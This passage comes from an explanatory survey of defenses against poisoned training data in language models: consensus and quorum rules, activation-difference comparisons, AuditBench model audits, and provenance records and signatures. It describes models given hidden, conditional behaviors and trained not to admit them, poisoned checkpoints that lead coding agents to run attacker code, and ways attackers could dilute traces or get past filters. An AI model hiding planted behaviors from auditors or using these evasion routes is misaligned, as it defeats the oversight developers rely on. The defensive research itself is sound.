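Here $c$ is the text so far and $\pi_i$ is the model trained on supplier $i$'s data. The developer then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the original model names the panda as its favorite animal 10% of the time, one teacher does so 50% of the time, and the other still does so 10% of the time. Averaging the two teachers would give 30%, but taking the minimum gives 10% before rescaling.

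A second rule changes a token's probability only if all the teachers move it in the same direction from the original model's value, and it then applies the smallest of their changes. For example, if one teacher raises the panda's probability from 10% to 50% and the other lowers it to 2%, the first rule takes the minimum, 2%, while the second keeps the original 10%.

In one test, both suppliers' data taught the student model to end its answers with a joke. The data also included number lists written by models that preferred either pandas or eagles. With the second rule, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the original model's.

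In another test, all four teachers learned to recognize what users wanted from short commands, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The student recognized 86–88% of the commands, up from 66% for the original model, and gave bad advice in 2.5–5.0% of its medical answers. A single teacher that hadn't been trained on bad advice blocked most of it, because the rule required all four to agree. The medical rates come from only 80 answers per student, so 2.5% is two answers.

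Unanimity also lets one supplier block something useful. When one of four suppliers left out the jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. A *quorum* rule, which required agreement from only three of the four, restored them in 104. But in the medical test, the same quorum produced 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 as the number of bad teachers rose from one to three. The quorum $q$ should satisfy

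$$\text{suppliers with the same unwanted effect}\;<\;q\;\le\;\text{suppliers that teach the skill}$$

and the developer usually knows neither number.

The defense assumes that the suppliers are independent. In the medical test, the three bad teachers were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so the test doesn't show how much independently collected datasets would agree. Narang and colleagues warn that one attacker could pose as several suppliers. Even honest suppliers could share a preference if they all used the same chatbot to write their answers. Consensus would then preserve the chatbot's preference, even though STIFLE's assumptions are most plausible in that situation.

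### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has already trained a model can compare it with the earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity at a middle layer:

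$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

They interpreted this difference by finding the words it most resembled inside the model, and by adding an enlarged copy of it to the model's activity while the model answered everyday requests. For a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the closest words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response included "a cozy cat coffee".

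The researchers gave these results to a language model, GPT-5, and let it ask the model under investigation five questions. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models (91%). When it could ask fifty questions but had no internal information, it identified the purpose for only 39%. Most of the models had learned false facts or bad advice, and only one, the student model with a preference for cats, was trained on subliminal data.

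Like spectral signatures, this comparison relies on a shift in internal representations. It doesn't require access to the suspect data or a group of clean samples within them, so it could work even when all the training data are poisoned. However, it requires a trusted earlier version of the model, and the training set must be narrow.

The second requirement is the more serious limitation. The trace seems to come from the subject that all the fine-tuning samples share, since a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of both, GPT-5's average grade was never above 2 out of 5, the minimum for recognizing the subject. In two of the three models tested, the false facts survived this mixing better than the trace did. An attacker whose samples are spread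 through a developer's ordinary training data could therefore change the model and leave a weaker trace.

### Auditing a trained model

In a *model audit*, auditors look for unwanted behavior without knowing in advance what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B to test audits. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is expressing skepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

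The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool had a second language model write many different openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools for examining the models' internals were less effective overall but sometimes helped. In one of the models skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

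The audits' success rate depended heavily on the models' training. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Poisoned answers in a fine-tuning dataset resemble the conversations more than the documents, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how audits would perform against them.

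Conditional behaviors are especially hard to find through questions. Asking Draganov and colleagues' models about their favorites easily exposed the simple preferences, but questioning didn't reliably expose the one that depended on a mention of Reagan. An auditor can sometimes discover the condition by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, which ordinary questions rarely revealed. When the auditor had the model invent users, many of them said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the model treated users from different companies. This method worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

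Audits extend testing on held-out inputs, but they rely on an auditor's judgment about which behavior is suspicious instead of a list of correct answers. AuditBench doesn't measure how often that judgment is wrong about an unmodified model. Every model in its main test had a planted behavior, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who receives ten suspicions about an ordinary model would need to investigate each one.

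### Records, access limits and signatures

No test of the data or the model can establish whether someone shifted the model's values on purpose, so a developer also needs records of where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing datasets in a form that nobody can overwrite and requiring more than one person to approve any change. They also recommend regularly checking each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if someone edits the file.

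During training, developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a signed record of each one, with its data sources, training settings and test results. If the model begins to favor one politician between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the developer knows which data to examine first. If the cause is one supplier, the developer can use the records to find what else that supplier contributed.

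Banerjee and Aarne advise particular caution with data written by the model being trained, because of subliminal learning. This precaution isn't sufficient, since Phantom Transfer also worked between different models. A record of which model wrote the Reagan data would not have looked suspicious either, because the preference came from the teacher's system prompt, so a useful record has to include the prompt too.

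Access limits should cover the filters as well as the data. An attacker who can read a filter can write samples that pass it, and one who can change it can make it less accurate. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that different teams build different filters, and that developers occasionally plant samples that the filters should catch. They acknowledge that dividing the work this way slows it and concentrates knowledge in a few people.

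They also calculate how little protection a good filter provides on its own. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A filter that removes 99.9% of the poison would force the attacker to plant about 250,000 documents instead. At 1,150 tokens each, these would make up only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A determined attacker could plant that much text on the open web, but would find it much harder to get it past a developer who accepts data only from a few known suppliers.

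A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA, an organization that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, explains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* why a hash alone isn't enough. In one common format for listing a program's components, an attacker can change both the program and the hash recorded in the list. Signing the list prevents this. Developers can also sign a finished model.

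Signatures on data don't protect a developer who starts from a model someone else has tampered with. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on attacks against coding agents, about both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, either of which can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. The records therefore have to cover every model a developer downloads.

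All these measures depend on trusted people and systems, whereas several classic defenses needed trusted samples. If a contractor signs a poisoned dataset, the signature is still valid and the hash still matches, so the records help only after someone has noticed the shift by other means.

### Comparing the defenses

The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and different definitions of success.

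| Defense | What the defender must have | What was shown | What was not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The suspect dataset and a model that can put a soft prompt into words | 18 of 20 prompts named the teacher's animal, and others revealed flattery or misalignment in selected preference data | Phantom Transfer data, or traits that arose by accident |
| Goodfire's predictions | Preference data and a model with interpretable internal concepts | Predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned | Preferences that no sample mentions |
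| STIFLE | Several varied datasets from one teacher | Removal of animal preferences from one small model | Other models, political preferences and conditional traits |
| Consensus | Several independent suppliers, and a record of who supplied each sample | Almost no animal preference and little bad medical advice, with the useful skills intact | Independently collected datasets, and suppliers who adapt to the rule |
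| Comparison of internal activity | The model from before and after narrow training | The broad purpose of training identified for 30 of 33 models | Hidden preferences other than one for cats |
| Model audit | Access to the trained model and a capable auditor | 35.5% success through conversation and 58.0% with the best tool | False alarms on unmodified models |
| Records and signatures | Secure storage and honest record-keepers | Recommendations only | How often they would stop or expose a real attack |
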